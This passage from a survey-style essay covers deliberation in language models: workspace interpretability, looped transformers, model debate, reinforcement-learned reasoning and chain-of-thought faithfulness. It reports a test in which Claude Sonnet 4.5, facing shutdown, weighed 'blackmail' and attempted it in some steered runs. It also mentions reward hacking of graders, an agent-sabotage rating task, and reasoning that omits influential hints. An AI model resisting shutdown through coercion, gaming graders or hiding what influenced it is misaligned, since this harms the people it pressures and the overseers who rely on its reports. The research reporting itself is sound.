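A link between the lens's output and the model's reports is unsurprising, because the lens detects words that the model might write. The experiments on reasoning are more informative. When the prompt was "the number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider", which appears in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the "spider" direction for the "ant" direction, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, this kind of swap produced the intended answer 70%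 of the time for Sonnet 4.5 and 54% for a smaller model.

The representation of "spider" might already contain some trace of "8", so exchanging it could simply swap one answer for another. Gurnee and colleagues checked this by exchanging the answers directly. Exchanging the intermediate concepts took effect at earlier layers than exchanging the answers, as expected if the model works out the animal first. In a calculation with three operations, (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 at successively later layers. These are good examples of dependent steps within a single forward pass.

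They also found that the model can use one concept for many purposes, as the theory of a shared workspace predicts. Exchanging "France" for "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. Across countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 of 192 exchanges gave the intended answer. Exchanges worked best for countries and poorly for numbers.

Much of the model's processing does not go through the J-space. In one experiment, the model read a Spanish passage while the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. When asked to name an author who wrote in the passage's language, the model answered Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez, but when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. Removing the most active J-space directions reduced accuracy on two-step questions almost to zero but barely affected accuracy on multiple-choice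 questions. This division resembles the one between Type 2 and Type 1 processing, though the resemblance partly follows from the researchers' definition of an automatic task, which includes independence from the J-space.

One result bears on whether a model acts for reasons. In a test scenario, Sonnet 4.5 learns from a company's emails that an executive who is having an affair plans to shut it down. Before the model wrote anything, the lens showed words such as "leverage" and "blackmail", but also "fake" and "fictional". The model never attempted blackmail in 180 runs. When the researchers removed the directions for "fictional" and similar words, it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. The consideration that the scenario was artificial therefore had some influence on the decision, but it was not the only influence, since in most of the altered runs the model still refused and gave ethical reasons.

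There is less evidence that the model compares options. In a simple choice between repeating an earlier decision and switching, both options appeared in the prompt, but only the appropriate one was strong in the J-space. The model may have compared them elsewhere or not at all.

Gurnee and colleagues do not claim to have found the whole architecture that the theory ascribes to the brain. They found no clearly separate modules competing to enter the workspace, and information moves forward through the layers in a single pass rather than circulating in recurrent loops. The lens also misses concepts that need more than one token. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), two leading proponents of the theory in neuroscience, say in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* that they exchanged several rounds of questions with the Anthropic team, which added some findings in response. For deliberation,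 the result suggests that ordinary training can produce a narrow shared channel without any division into modules.

### The workspace in looped transformers

In the brain, recurrent activity is thought to keep the contents of the workspace available. In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, Wang and Reid (2026) therefore looked for the same kind of workspace in two looped language models. Ouro runs its full stack of 48 layers four times. Huginn repeats a block of four layers, 16 times in these experiments, and receives the original input again each time. Wang and Reid compared both models with Qwen3.6-27B, an ordinary transformer.

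Researchers at another company found a workspace in all three models they tested: Qwen, Ouro and Huginn. Swapping concepts had worked in 40% of trials on Claude, and it worked in 42% on Qwen and 38% on Ouro, which is a useful replication. It worked in only 13% on Huginn, but Huginn also often answered the questions incorrectly without a swap.

Ouro is trained to produce a readable prediction at the end of every loop, and the next loop then rebuilds the concepts it needs rather than simply keeping them. When Wang and Reid exchanged a concept only in the second loop, the exchange succeeded 21% of the time. In the failures, the substituted answer typically reached seventh place among the possible words by the end of that loop, then fell to 44th by the end of the fourth, while the original answer returned to first. Like the maze networks that recovered after someone replaced their hidden state,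 Ouro need not detect an error to recover, since its later loops still have access to the original question. Ouro kept all its correct answers when one concept was removed from the second loop, but only 14% of them when ten were removed.

Huginn appears to hold an answer across all 16 repetitions, but it was working out the answer again each time, with a memory of only about two repetitions. When the researchers stopped supplying the input halfway through, the answer became unreadable within one repetition. When they replaced the input with a different question, even after 12 repetitions, the output always changed to the new question's answer. This is like the very limited working memory of a person who could keep a conclusion in mind only while rereading the question.

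One example comes closer to a comparison of alternatives. When asked which currency the boot-shaped country used before 2002, Ouro correctly answered the Italian lira. The wrong answer, "euro", was most prominent in the second loop and then declined, while "Italy" grew stronger with every loop. Huginn answered "the Euro", and "Italy" hardly appeared in its workspace. This is consistent with answers competing until the better supported one wins, but it is a single question. Taufeeque and colleagues found connections by which one route suppresses another in Sokoban, but nobody has found such connections between the answers here.

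The two looped models differ in size, training and design, so comparing them cannot show which difference matters. The lens also cannot detect anything that does not currently influence the output, including a concept the model is holding for later. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) reports J-space representations in Mamba, another kind of recurrent model, which passes its state from token to token instead of from loop to loop.

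### Modules that are whole models

Some systems use complete language models as modules that communicate through conversation. Du and colleagues (2023) had several copies of one model read each other's answers and revise their own, which improved their arithmetic. But Smit and colleagues (2024) found that such debates did not reliably beat simpler methods, such as sampling several answers from one model and taking a vote. A good test of debate therefore has to separate any benefit of the conversation from the benefit of combining several answers.

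Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026), in *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, adapted a procedure they had used with people. Each group contained three small models from different companies: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5-nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. First, each model answered alone and gave a short reason. The three then tried to agree, exchanging messages of about seven words each for up to ten rounds. In three of the four studies, each model then gave a new answer in private, with access to the whole conversation.

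The tasks were to estimate how many disks were in a jar, judge whether a machine-learning conference had accepted a paper, rate whether an AI agent was secretly sabotaging its task, and predict results at the 2026 football World Cup. In all four, the groups' agreed answers had a lower error than the average of the same models' opening answers. For the jars, the squared difference between the logarithms of the estimate and the true number fell from 0.195 to 0.164. Models that saw each other's estimates but could not talk improved less, so conversation helped more than seeing the estimates alone.

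| Task | Did three copies of one model gain by talking? | Best single model compared with the mixed group |
|---|---|---|
| Disks in a jar | No | Gemini was better |
| Conference papers | No | Claude was better |
| Detecting sabotage | Not tested | Claude showed no clear difference |
| World Cup | Not tested | Gemini was better |

Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues conclude that the benefit depends on diversity. Their results for groups made of copies of one model support this, at least in the two tasks where they tried them. But a mixed group can also improve because its weaker members move towards the answer of a stronger one, and a group of copies has no stronger member to follow. This explanation is plausible because the best single model beat the mixed group in three of the four tasks. Mixed groups would still be useful if it is right, because Gemini was best on jars and football but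 worst on papers and sabotage, so a user could not have known in advance which model to trust.

As with AlphaZero's search, much of the deliberation is in the procedure. The researchers had several models give opinions, let them revise those opinions, and ended the conversation when all of them agreed. It is harder to tell whether the arguments persuaded the models. In the sabotage task, 417 of 447 private ratings repeated the value the group had agreed on, which we would expect if the models were persuaded, but also if they deferred to the group. With the jars, the private estimates were at least as accurate as the agreed ones for all 14 pictures, and more accurate on average, so there the models did more than copy the consensus.

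## What does reasoning in text add?

A single model can also read the reasoning it has already written. Each forward pass can start from the earlier written steps, so the model can carry out longer sequences of dependent steps than its layers allow in one pass. Training models to reason this way with reinforcement learning has produced large gains on problems whose answers a program can check. The text these models write contains some real changes of plan, but also many checks that change nothing. There is little evidence so far that writing more of it improves judgement on questions without a checkable answer.

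### How writing makes a transformer recurrent

Inside a transformer, information moves only upwards through the layers, so a layer can use what lower layers computed at earlier positions, but not what higher layers computed there. If an intermediate result first appears near the top of the stack, few layers remain to use it, and the lower layers cannot use it even at later positions.

Writing the result down gets around this, because each token the model writes enters the next forward pass at the bottom layer. In symbols,

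textₜ = textₜ₋₁ + token chosen by the network from textₜ₋₁

Reasoning in text has the same form as a recurrent network, with the text in place of the hidden state. To compute 17 × 24, a model can write 17 × 20 = 340 and then 17 × 4 = 68, so the pass that produces 408 only has to add two numbers already in the text.

A written token carries much less information than a hidden state. With a vocabulary of about 130,000 tokens, one token carries at most 17 bits, while a hidden state in a large model has thousands of numbers. But text lasts longer. The looped model Huginn loses an answer within one or two repetitions if its input disappears, while a model that has written "340" can look it up thousands of tokens later. The drawback is that a model can't erase what it has written. If it writes 58 instead of 68, the mistake will be part of the input to every later pass, and the model can revise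 it only by writing a correction further on.

### From scratchpads to reasoning models

Nye and colleagues (2021) trained transformers to write intermediate results on a "scratchpad" for tasks such as long addition and predicting the output of a short program. Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found that a large enough model can do this without extra training. Before each question, they put eight worked examples that gave the reasoning and then the answer. PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion weights, then solved 57% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 18% when the examples gave only answers. Kojima and colleagues (2022) improved results greatly without any examples by adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt.

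Wei and colleagues also checked whether the extra tokens helped only by giving the model more computation. In one test the model wrote a row of dots before its answer, and in another it gave its reasoning after the answer. Neither did much better than answering directly. So for those models, both the content of the steps and their position before the answer mattered.

Prompting can only draw out reasoning that a model has already learned to imitate. Zelikman and colleagues (2022) went further. They had a model write many chains of thought, kept those that led to correct answers, and trained the model on them. Reinforcement learning extends this idea by also making the unsuccessful chains less likely. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, dates OpenAI's first convincing results with such training to mid-2023. The company released its first reasoning model, o1, the following year. OpenAI (2024)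 says the o1 models were trained with large-scale reinforcement learning to reason using a chain of thought, but gives few details of the method. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a comparable model and explained how it was trained.

### How DeepSeek trained a model to reason

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, started from a model with 671 billion weights that had learned only to predict text. They first trained a version called R1-Zero using reinforcement learning alone. A short template instructed the model to put its reasoning between two markers and then give an answer, without specifying what the reasoning should contain.

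For each question, the model writes 16 attempts. A program then checks each answer, either by comparing it with the known solution to a mathematics problem or by running code against tests. The model is rewarded for a correct answer and for following the format, but nothing grades the reasoning itself. The researchers avoided using a neural network as the grader here because they had found that models learn to exploit such a grader's mistakes in long training runs.

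The method then compares each attempt with the others on the same question. If rᵢ is the reward of attempt i, its advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the rewards) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose the question is 17 × 24 and the model makes four attempts, all in the right format, so that only correctness separates them:

| Attempt | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 340 + 68 = 408 | 1 | +1.73 |
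| 340 + 58 = 398 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 425 − 7 = 418 | 0 | −0.58 |
| "About 400" | 0 | −0.58 |

The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so the correct attempt gets a score of 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73. Training makes the text of that attempt more likely and the text of the other three less likely. Two other terms in the formula limit how much the model changes in one update and how far it drifts from a recent copy of itself.

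If three of the four attempts were correct, each correct one would get an advantage of only +0.58, and the wrong one would get −1.73. A rare success therefore has more influence than a common one. If all four were correct or all four were wrong, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the question, so training needs problems the model can solve only some of the time. An attempt that reached 408 through two errors that cancelled out would get the same reward as one with sound reasoning.

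R1-Zero's training consisted of 10,400 updates, each based on 32 questions. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a US high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common answer from several attempts raised this to 86.7%. On another set of problems, accuracy at the hardest level rose from about 55% to 90%, while accuracy at the easier levels soon reached 90% to 95% and stayed there.

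The attempts also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. The reward did not depend on length, so longer attempts must have succeeded more often, at least for some problems. Part of the growth came from a higher length limit. At update 8,200 the researchers doubled the maximum from 32,768 tokens to 65,536, and both length and accuracy jumped.

Guo and colleagues highlight an "aha moment", in which the model stops in the middle of an algebra problem, writes "wait" several times, and goes back over its steps. The number of words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" grew by a factor of five to seven during training, but the attempts also got much longer, so the share of such words may have risen far less. The model may also have picked up the habit from its original training text. According to an appendix, that text included a good deal of worked reasoning, and some of the web pages in it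 contained many answers written by OpenAI's models.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. The researchers trained the finished model, DeepSeek-R1, first on several thousand examples of readable reasoning, and added a reward for keeping to one language. In a test on a smaller model, that reward slightly lowered performance on programming problems. DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME, only slightly above R1-Zero's score, so making the reasoning read more like a person's barely improved accuracy in mathematics.

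### Four ways to use more computation

Writing a longer chain of reasoning is one way to use test-time compute. A user can also sample many answers and take a vote, have a verifier choose among them, or ask the model to revise its answer. These methods differ a good deal in how much they improve the answers.

Longer chains of reasoning help most on hard problems with definite answers, but each further gain takes more computation. When OpenAI introduced o1, it reported that accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of computation, so each doubling gave a similar improvement. Muennighoff and colleagues (2025) forced a model to keep reasoning by replacing its end-of-reasoning marker with "Wait". Its AIME score rose from 50% to 57% and then levelled off. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema and colleagues (2025) built tasks on which longer reasoning lowers accuracy, such as simple counting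 questions padded with irrelevant numbers. Guo and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1 uses more tokens for harder problems but still reasons too long about some easy ones.

Voting needs no judge, but it only makes the most common answer more likely to win. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and each of six wrong answers 10% of the time, a vote over many samples will almost always be right. But if it gives the right answer 30% of the time and one wrong answer 35% of the time, adding samples makes that wrong answer more likely to win.

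With a reliable verifier, one success is enough. A model that solves a problem in 5% of its attempts will solve it at least once in 50 attempts with a probability of

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ = 0.92

Brown and colleagues (2024) found gains of this kind on real programming problems, where the share that a model solved at least once rose from 16% with one attempt to 56% with 250. Tests or a proof checker can pick out the correct attempt. A learned verifier is less dependable, because more attempts also mean more chances to find a wrong answer that it accepts. Cobbe and colleagues (2021) saw this effect in an early study of school mathematics, where accuracy rose up to about 400 attempts and then fell.

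Revision has had the most mixed results. Huang and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 to review its own answers to school mathematics problems without telling it which were wrong, and its accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5%. Snell and colleagues (2024) trained a model to revise, and it still turned about 38% of its correct answers into wrong ones unless something selected the best version afterwards. They also found that the best way to use a fixed amount of compute depends on the problem. Revising one attempt worked well on easier questions, harder ones needed a mix of revisions and fresh starts, and using a larger model worked better for the hardest ones.

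The four methods relate differently to deliberation. Voting over separate attempts provides several alternatives, but each is produced without reference to the others. In a longer chain, a model can in principle compare and revise as it goes, but whether it does depends on what the chain contains.

### What the written reasoning contains

In *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) classified 277,534 steps of mathematical reasoning, nearly all from DeepSeek-R1. They treated each paragraph as a step and sorted the steps into 17 categories, such as deduction, proposing a hypothesis, switching to another approach, checking earlier work and explaining why an attempt failed. Experts labelled 9,841 steps and a language model labelled the rest. The two agreed well overall but much less on the rarer categories. The measured agreement may also be too high, because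 the experts corrected labels that the same system had already filled in.

Some of the revisions are substantial, in that the model notices a conflict, diagnoses its cause and changes its method accordingly. In one geometry problem, the model used a diagram's coordinates to calculate that a triangle had an area of 81, although the problem gave an area of 288 for part of it. The model recognised the contradiction, worked out that the coordinates were only for drawing the figure, and started again without them. Chen and colleagues describe such sequences as uncommon. More often, the model restarted without identifying what had gone wrong.

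Checks made after the first full answer mostly repeated the earlier reasoning and rarely helped. DeepSeek-R1 corrected only five wrong answers, and all five corrections were to the format. QwQ, Alibaba's reasoning model, corrected none and changed three right answers to wrong ones.

The researchers then took 62 cases in which a model had failed to correct itself, cut the text off after the wrong answer, and prompted the model to look for the cause of the error, consider what else it could have done, and adjust its strategy. It reached the right answer in 43 of them. Some of this gain may come from trying again, since all these answers were known to be wrong and the prompt pushed the model to look for a mistake. Even so, the result shows that the models could often solve problems that their usual way of checking had failed to correct.

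Hypotheses also came later in DeepSeek-R1's unsuccessful chains, on average 47% of the way through, compared with 35% in successful ones. One chain ended with a wrong answer that the model justified by "the time I've spent and the references I recall", though it had no references to consult. This pattern fits a model that guesses after its other methods have failed, so the difficulty may cause the late guesses rather than the reverse.

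Many steps also seem unnecessary. For ten problems, the researchers replaced individual steps with incompatible ones, let the model continue, and checked whether it still reached the right answer. On a scale where 1 means a step was essential, the steps averaged 0.41. After the researchers removed the dispensable steps, the average was 0.88.

MiniMax-M2, a newer model, behaves somewhat differently from DeepSeek-R1. It wrote about three times as many steps and was more accurate. Unlike R1's, its hypotheses did not come later in failed attempts than in successful ones, and it checked its work more often when it was right than when it was wrong. It still rarely diagnosed its errors. The finding that checks are mostly empty is therefore best read as applying to the reasoning models of early 2025.

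The length of a chain of reasoning is partly determined before the chain begins. In *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models*, Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a linear probe on the hidden state at the marker that opens the reasoning. Its predictions of the number of reasoning tokens correlated with the actual number at up to 0.84. The probe might only be detecting how hard the question is, so they also changed the hidden states directly, adding or subtracting a small multiple of the difference between the averages for hard and easy problems. Subtracting it made the reasoning shorter and usually less accurate, while the final answer stayed the same length. Adding it made the reasoning longer and raised average accuracy by 0.5 to 2.4 percentage points, depending on the model. At least part of the effect comes from a change in the probability of the marker that ends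 the reasoning, which becomes more likely with subtraction and less likely with addition.

This is good evidence that the network governs how long it continues, though by a different mechanism from the one De Neys proposes for people. In his model, thinking stops when the uncertainty between two intuitions has fallen far enough. In the network, an estimate made at the start has a large influence on the length of the reasoning. The correlation of 0.84 still leaves about 30% of the variation in length unexplained, and what happens during the reasoning may account for some of that. The driver at the flooded bridge might similarly give herself a minute to decide, and take longer if the two routes turned out to be close.

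### Does reinforcement learning add abilities or select them?

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning by the share of problems each solved in at least one of k attempts. The trained models did better with a single attempt, but the original models caught up and usually overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts.

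An invented case with two problems shows how this can happen:

| | Success rate on problem A | Success rate on problem B | Average with 1 attempt | Average within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 2% | 16% | almost 100% |
| After training | 95% | 0% | 47.5% | 50% |

Training has made the model far more reliable on A, but it no longer solves B, which it used to solve occasionally. Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, and narrows the range of what it tries. Training a model on a stronger model's reasoning did add new solutions.

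DeepSeek's account partly supports them. Guo and colleagues write that exposure to worked reasoning let the original model generate plausible candidate solutions, and reinforcement learning could then pick out and strengthen the good ones. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, similarly speaks of "unlocking" pretrained models' ability to form chains of thought.

One reply is that the test overstates the original models' ability. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would find the right answer within 256 attempts about 23% of the time. Wen and colleagues (2025) counted an attempt only if the answer was right and another model judged the reasoning correct. On that measure, the trained models stayed ahead however many attempts were allowed. Another reply is that the training runs were too short and too narrow. In *ProRL*, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a small model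 for over 2,000 updates on a wider range of tasks, including logic puzzles, and it learned to solve some tasks that the original model failed on every attempt.

The distinction also becomes less clear as chains get longer. Suppose a solution needs 20 steps and the original model gets each one right 70% of the time. It will complete the solution about once in 1,250 attempts. If training only raises the success rate at each step to 98%, the model will complete it two times out of three. With 100 steps, the original model would in practice never succeed, so success after training would look like a new ability in an outside test, even though the original model could already take each step. AlphaZero's training also works by making good moves more probable.

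By September 2026, according to Pachocki, reasoning models were carrying out research projects and starting to advance science. A few hundred samples from a model not yet trained to reason seem unlikely to produce the same work, so Yue and colleagues' result probably does not extend to the longest tasks. But it has not been refuted for the most advanced models, because outsiders cannot run the versions that existed before reasoning training. Improvements in the first stage of training may also explain much of the progress, since Pachocki reports that the models have become much smarter even without written reasoning.

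### Did "The Illusion of Thinking" find a collapse?

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) of Apple tested reasoning models on puzzles whose size they could increase. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, and the models had to list them all. Reasoning models did no better than ordinary ones on small puzzles but did better on medium-sized ones. Beyond a certain size, the accuracy of both fell to zero. As the puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models began to write less, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the algorithm did not help much.

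Critics soon found flaws in the test. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, pointed out that models scored zero on some river-crossing puzzles that had no solution. He also argued that the full list of moves for the largest towers exceeded the output limit, and reported that models did well when asked for a short program to generate the moves.

The first criticism is correct, and it invalidates much of the river-crossing result. Output length explains less, because the models already failed at around eight to ten disks, which take between 255 and 1,023 moves and fit easily within the output limit. Occasional errors could explain those failures. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time will complete eight disks without an error 77% of the time, ten disks 36% of the time, and twelve disks only 2% of the time. This looks like a collapse on a graph even though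 the model's accuracy on each move is the same throughout.

Later work fits this reading. Meyerson and colleagues (2025) had language models solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes over a million moves, without an error. They gave the models the strategy, asked for one move at a time, and chose each move by vote. The surrounding program supplied the control that the models lacked in Apple's test.

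Slips do not explain why the models wrote less as the puzzles grew, and the replies to Apple's paper do not refute that finding. If the models set the length of their reasoning partly in advance, as Sheng and colleagues found, they may estimate it poorly for problems larger than any in their training data. That would be a weakness in how they control their effort.

The claim that reasoning models break down in general after a few hundred dependent steps has not held up, since models with that limit could not do the work that Pachocki describes in 2026. The newer results do not show how long a list of moves a model could now write without help, because these systems operate computers and can write a program when a task calls for a thousand mechanical moves. Apple's test did not allow models to do this.

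### Does longer reasoning reduce bias?

If written reasoning worked like reflective thought in the older dual-process accounts, more of it should weaken the biases that psychologists attribute to intuition. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, tested this with 30 short management scenarios covering six biases. Each scenario had a neutral version and one with a feature that should not affect the answer, such as an arbitrary number for anchoring, the tendency of estimates to move towards a number that someone has just seen. Models answered on a numbered scale with n options, and the bias score was

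s = k × (average with the feature − average without it) / (n − 1)

where k is 1 or −1, chosen so that a positive score means a shift in the direction typical of people. If an arbitrary number moves the average answer from 5 to 6.6 on an 11-point scale, s is 0.16.

Across seven models and 12,350 answers, reasoning models were no less biased than similar models without reasoning. The size of their bias was 0.031 higher, a difference that could easily be chance. Bias also did not reliably shrink as a model wrote more. Anchoring appeared in all seven models, with an average score of 0.16. Framing the same options as gains or as losses shifted the models' choices in the opposite direction from people's. Asking the models to restate every number in the question before answering reduced anchoring slightly in all five scenarios that tested it, but with so few scenarios this too could be chance.

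The models did not reason for long. Kraishan requested limits of up to 8,192 tokens, but GPT-5.1 used under 120 on average whatever the limit, and Claude Haiku 4.5 used about 620 at most. DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3 often ignored the lowest limit. The highest average for any scenario was about 3,400 tokens, so the study does not cover reasoning that runs to tens of thousands. Knipper and colleagues (2025) had found that QwQ and DeepSeek-R1 resisted framing better than other models. Kraishan considers the two studies' findings compatible, since both mean that reasoning models do not respond to framing as people do.

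Some of the measured "bias" may be sensible. Loss aversion is the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. The models leaned strongly the other way, but Kraishan notes that someone maximising the expected payoff would do the same on these questions. A large score may therefore not always reflect an error that more thought should remove.

There are reasons to expect extra text to leave some biases in place. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) traces biases in language models to human errors in the training text, to how transformers process word order, and to feedback from biased people. A chain of thought comes from the same weights, and the model rereads the misleading number on each new pass. The models could still be deliberating, because reflective thought, as Evans and Stanovich define it, can give wrong answers.

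Kraishan did not test the strongest models of 2026, and their successes in science and programming are a poor guide to how well they would do on such questions. Pachocki writes that current training generally improves easily measured abilities faster than those that are hard to quantify. The kind of training that produced R1-Zero rewards answers that a program can check, such as the answer to an AIME problem. A manager's estimate has no answer key, so this training would never have rewarded a model for ignoring an irrelevant number when making one.

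## Is the written reasoning what produces the answer?

Written reasoning helps produce the answer when a problem is too long for the model to solve in one forward pass. On easier questions, a model often gives the same answer with or without it. In some experiments, the text helps even though its content is unrelated to the problem.

If the written reasoning doesn't affect the answer, its steps aren't deliberation, however sensible they look. A model might generate a comparison of two routes that favors the bridge. If it would have recommended the bridge without writing the comparison, then the comparison didn't produce the recommendation, just as people's explanations for their choice of cards in Wason's task didn't produce their choices.

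Suppose a model asked to multiply 17 by 24 writes "17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68" and then answers 408. It may have read the two numbers and added them. It may also have worked out 408 before it wrote anything, in which case the text didn't contribute to the answer. Or the extra tokens may have given it room to compute the product in its hidden states, in which case a row of dots would have worked equally well. The text would be the same in all three cases. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful to the degree that it describes how the model produced the answer.

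### Cutting the reasoning short

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, interfered with the reasoning of a model with 175 billion weights on eight multiple-choice tests. The chains were short, averaging four sentences. The researchers cut each chain after every sentence, made the model answer immediately, and checked whether it gave the same answer as after the full chain. Four of the tests show the range of results:

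| Test | Accuracy without a chain | Accuracy with a chain | How often cutting the chain changed the answer (average over cutting points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra word problems | 28% | 43% | 44% |
| Logic questions | 42% | 43% | 26% |
| Choosing how a text continues | 71% | 66% | 12% |
| Easy school science | 96% | 96% | 2% |

The model relied heavily on its written reasoning for algebra and hardly at all for easy science questions. On the logic questions, the written reasoning often changed the answer but barely improved accuracy.

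In another test, the researchers inserted a mistake into the reasoning and let the model continue from there. In one problem, 30% of an invented people own a television, and 24% of those own at least four. The model had to work out what share of the whole population owns at least four, which is 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in its reasoning, the model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%. Across the eight tasks, inserting mistakes mattered most on nearly the same ones as cutting the reasoning did. Rewording the reasoning made little difference to accuracy, so its benefit did not come from information hidden in the phrasing.

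An unchanged answer is harder to interpret than a changed one. A model may be able to reach the answer either through the text or within a single forward pass, in which case it could still answer correctly with the text removed. These chains were also short and came from a model not trained to reason at length. But Chen, Wu and colleagues found that many steps in the longer chains that reasoning models write also seem unnecessary.

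### Influences that the text leaves out

A chain of thought can lead to the answer and still omit something that influenced it. Turpin and colleagues (2023) planted misleading cues in prompts, such as a pattern in the positions of the correct answers or a suggestion credited to an authority. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that these cues changed the models' answers without appearing in their written reasoning.

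In 2025, a different Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran a similar test on reasoning models. They added six types of hint to multiple-choice questions and looked at the cases where a hint changed the answer. Young reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so a longer explanation was not necessarily more complete.

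Young repeated the test on 12 reasoning models with publicly available weights, using 498 questions and the same six types of hint. The models acknowledged the hints at rates ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Training type and model family predicted the rate better than model size did. The models were least likely to acknowledge hints that appealed to consistency (35.5%) or to a user's opinion (53.9%).

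These figures depend partly on how researchers decide what counts as an acknowledgement. A model can mention a professor's opinion without indicating that the opinion influenced it. When Young applied three classification methods to the same 10,276 cases, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For hints based on a user's opinion, some of the methods agreed barely more often than by chance.

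Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that leaving out a hint may make an explanation incomplete without making it false. They tested three small models, which failed to mention the hint in at least 80% of the cases where it changed their answer. They then sampled many chains of thought for each question. When the hint was a Stanford professor's opinion, one model had about a 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 chains, though the other two stayed below 50%. Sampling more chains made little difference when the hint was a piece of code or a mark beside the answer.

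That 90% is less reassuring than it sounds. If each attempt had only a 13% chance of mentioning the professor, the chance of at least one mention in 16 attempts would be

1 − 0.87¹⁶ = 0.89

So a model can usually omit the hint and still do well on this measure.

Zaman and Srivastava's other argument is stronger. Causal mediation analysis separates the part of a cause's effect that passes through an intermediate step from the part that bypasses it. They treated the hint as the cause and the chain as the intermediate step, and found that even chains that did not mention the hint carried part of its effect. For example, a model told that a professor favours B may write plausible arguments for B that then lead it to answer B. In that case, the text helps produce the answer, but a reader cannot tell from it why the model argued for B.

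Hint tests therefore show that written reasoning is often an incomplete record. They do not show that it is idle.

### Dots instead of words

Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) showed in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* that meaningless text can be useful. They trained a small four-layer transformer to determine whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero in every digit, ignoring carries. For the list 05, 75, 22 and 13, the answer is yes, because the first digits of 75, 22 and 13 add up to 10, and so do their second digits.

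Given 12 numbers of three digits each, a transformer that answered immediately was right 66% of the time, close to guessing. A transformer that first produced a row of dots was right 100% of the time. The dots contain no information about the numbers, but each one adds a position where the network can compute. The network can add one pair of numbers at one dot and a different pair at another, and the next layer can check whether any number in the list completes a triple.

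The network learned to do this only with special training, in which half the examples had dots and the other half had written reasoning that listed the sums of the pairs, which a network can compute all at once. When Pfau and colleagues trained only on dots, accuracy stayed at about 71% on a slightly longer version of the task. Training on reasoning in which later steps depended on earlier ones did not teach the network to use dots either.

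Dots also cannot replace every kind of written step. The network processes all the dots in parallel, so they add width but no serial depth. A transformer with any practical number of dots therefore remains in TC⁰, so it probably cannot track the five cups through arbitrarily long lists.

Wei and colleagues, and later Lanham and colleagues, found that dots did not help earlier language models. Some larger models do benefit, even without special training. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) tested DeepSeek V3, which is not trained to reason at length. With a long enough filler sequence, its accuracy rose from 54% to about 72% on questions such as "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?" and from 31% to 61% on short systems of equations. Counting or reciting the alphabet helped about as much as dots on the Mozart-style questions, but scrambled sequences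 helped less. A large Qwen model gained only slightly on one task and nothing on addition.

In a simplified version of the equations, a = 51, b = 2a − 21, and the model must find 3b − 79. It has to work out that b = 81 before it can reach the answer, 164. Brauer and colleagues could read such intermediate values from the hidden states at the dots. To check whether the model used them, they took pairs of problems with the same arithmetic but different values of b, and copied what the model had stored at the dots in one problem into its run on the other. The answer implied by the copied value typically rose from 236th to 15th in the model's ranking of possible next tokens. The model's answer changed in 35% of cases, but it became the implied answer in only 6%. What the model computes at the dots therefore influences its answer, but other factors do too.

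Brauer and colleagues also compared dots with written reasoning on these equations. With dots, the intermediate values appeared at successively later layers, in the same order as when the model answered immediately, but spread over more positions. With written reasoning, each value appeared in the hidden states just before the model wrote it. The model therefore does not seem to use its written steps only in the way it uses dots.

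### Reasoning copied from another maze

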